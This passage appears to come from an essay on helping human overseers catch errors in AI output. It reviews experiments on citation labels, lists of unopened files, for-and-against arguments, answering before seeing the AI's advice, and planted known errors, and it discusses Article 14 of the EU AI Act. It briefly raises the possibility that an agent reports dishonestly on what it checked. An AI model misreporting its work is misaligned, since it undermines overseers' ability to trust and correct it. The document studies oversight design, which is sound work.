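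Without filtering, most mutants also waste reviewers' time. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), only about 15% of Google's mutants were useful at first. Leaving out lines that record log messages, set time limits or configure options raised this to about 80%, and later refinements to 89%. Google's engineers maintain more than a hundred such filtering rules by hand, guided by programmers who click "Not useful". Some of the rules also hide useful mutants. Even after filtering, 1% of code changes had 43 or more undetected mutants, so the tool limits how many it shows.

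AI agents can receive the same feedback. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a system that returns undetected mutants to an agent that has written both a bug fix and its test. The prompt includes a warning that the fix may miss the same cases as the test, and an instruction to strengthen both.

### Labels for supported claims

An AI search engine could similarly replace its citation count with labels that mark each citation as supporting the claim, not supporting it, or unchecked. Researchers already use software to make such judgments in audits, but no experiment seems to have tested whether the labels help readers reject false claims.

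The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which every source was real and relevant. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources reduced participants' agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised their agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. If agreement is treated as acceptance, d′ rose from −0.33 to 0.15. It started below zero because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers seem more believable. Sources corrected this, but participants could still barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources also made participants spend longer on each question. When the answer was wrong, the average time rose from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

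Labels might help more because they would reach people who don't open sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the answer they were given was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any, though this may be because careful people were more likely to open sources.

The labels would need their own audit. Suppose 60 of 100 citations support their claims, and the software labels 54 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40 as supporting. The label's likelihood ratio is 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and a citation that has the label supports its claim 87% of the time. That is a large improvement on 60%, but a reader who trusts the labels will miss the eight wrong labels, and would be less likely to open those sources than without labels.

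### What the agent did not find or check

A display could list the files an agent never opened and the facts it couldn't find, since a gap is often more informative than a full set of ticks. Software can compile the list of unopened files from the record of the agent's actions, as Smyth and colleagues did, so that list doesn't have to depend on the agent's honesty.

A checklist could help reviewers find errors that are hard to find by reading. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems to review. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong number because the reviewer has to know what should be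 there, and a checklist is well suited to showing this.

However, people may not act on a list of gaps. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people searched images for rare targets while an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. With this feedback, they did not search more thoroughly or miss fewer targets. A list of unopened files might work better, because it would tell overseers something they could not see for themselves. But nobody seems to have tested whether overseers given such a list catch more errors.

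### Contradictions and opposing arguments

Some wrong answers contain evidence that they are wrong. One response in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

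This suggests that software could help by highlighting contradictions. But the contradictions occurred naturally rather than being assigned at random, and they appeared in the explanations for only three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the right answers had a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject because of a harmless inconsistency. If an interface highlights contradictions, people may also put more trust in wrong answers that have none.

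Another approach is to give overseers arguments both for and against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

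| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the sensitivity (d′) figures don't support that. Showing the model's full reasoning produced about the same d′, though it also made people more willing to accept answers in general. Arguments on both sides are therefore most attractive where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But with only about 100 wrong answers per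 group, the difference between 46.9% and 54.2% could easily be due to chance.

Showing arguments on both sides may also distract people who don't need them. When participants said they already knew the answer to a problem, they correctly judged 61.5% of the model's answers with these arguments and 80.0% with no explanation, although these groups were small.

Participants' ratings would have been a poor way to choose a format. When people said the model's full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the reasoning had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

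### Judging before seeing the aid

An overseer who forms an opinion before seeing the aid's has something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Two designs showed its suggestion immediately. Three others were meant to make people think for themselves. One required an initial answer, another imposed a 30-second wait, and the third showed the suggestion only on request.

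| | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The designs that encouraged thinking reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy, so participants must also have rejected more correct suggestions. A rough calculation from the table suggests they accepted about 67% of the correct suggestions, compared with 72% when the system showed them immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit may have come from interrupting participants in any way, not specifically from having them answer first.

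Participants also found these designs more complex. When the suggestion was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly at the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, while others did not. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to replace.

Later experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) support the effect on wrong advice. Participants judged defendants from witness statements with help from a fictitious AI system, and its wrong assessments reduced their accuracy more when they saw them before making their own judgment. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

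People who make their own judgment before seeing an AI system's may dismiss good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. Some had to record their own findings before they saw the AI system's. They agreed with the system less often than those who saw its findings from the start, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower. The system was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its findings from the start performed only slightly better than the others, because they also followed more of its mistakes.

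Confidence may explain some of this reluctance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people. Each additional point of confidence in their initial answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to the AI system's answer by 42%. This held after adjusting for whether the system was right.

In medicine, accuracy has depended little on whether the clinician or the AI system gives an opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians, whose diagnoses were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% accurate when the clinicians did, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians using ordinary resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of research on lung scans,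 cites two studies in which radiologists found about two percentage points more nodules when they read the scan alone before seeing the AI results, though this took longer.

People who answer a question before seeing a language model's advice still need other help deciding whether to follow it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered first. Three further interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and participants sometimes became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

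These experiments delayed a recommendation, not a completeness metric. Delaying a metric should be less risky, because an overseer loses little by ignoring a signal with a likelihood ratio close to 1, compared with ignoring a system that is right 90% of the time. The purchasing manager, for instance, could estimate the five-year cost from the price list before looking at the ticks. This would take some time but would expose the misread service charge.

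### Planting known errors

An organisation can directly measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the material they review. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system then tells the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

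Planted threats also make up for the rarity of real ones. When targets are rare, people are less likely to report seeing one, and both their hit rate and their false alarm rate fall, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The same could happen to someone who reviews hundreds of correct reports in a row.

Becker and colleagues found that planted targets can partly reverse the tendency to miss rare targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in only 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with planted targets and feedback, the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary trials, compared with 68.0% without the extra trials. Their false alarms did not increase significantly. But the extra trials made up a quarter of the students' work,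 and few companies could devote that large a share of their work to planted targets.

The benefit was also narrow. In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters in the planted trials, and they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, without inspecting more of the display. A company that planted only arithmetic errors might therefore train its reviewers to find those errors but not to notice a misread price list.

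The planted errors also have to look real. When 51 screeners rated 600 projected images at the same airport, they judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners recognise a planted weapon because it looks artificial, their hit rate will overstate how well they detect real ones.

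Overseers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the work originally contained about 12 divided by 0.6, or 20, real errors, and eight remain. The estimate is rough, because a reviewer who found 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would leave between 3 and 19 real errors. It is also too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. Someone must remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

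Measuring false alarms is just as important. Litvak did not count how often the AI reviewers reported errors that weren't there, so a system that flagged every sentence could have scored close to 100. Combining several systems finds more errors but also produces more false alarms, which someone has to check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon require some attention to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the output informs a human decision or recommends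 one.

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

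Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since people in Skitka's flight simulator and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues still made many errors after being warned. Article 14 does not require providers to show that overseers reject more wrong output with a given display than without it. The EU's standards committee could fill this gap in its standards for complying with the Act, which the postponement gives it time to publish. Providers that follow those standards will be presumed to comply. The committee could ask them to report hit rates and false alarm rates from tests with known errors.
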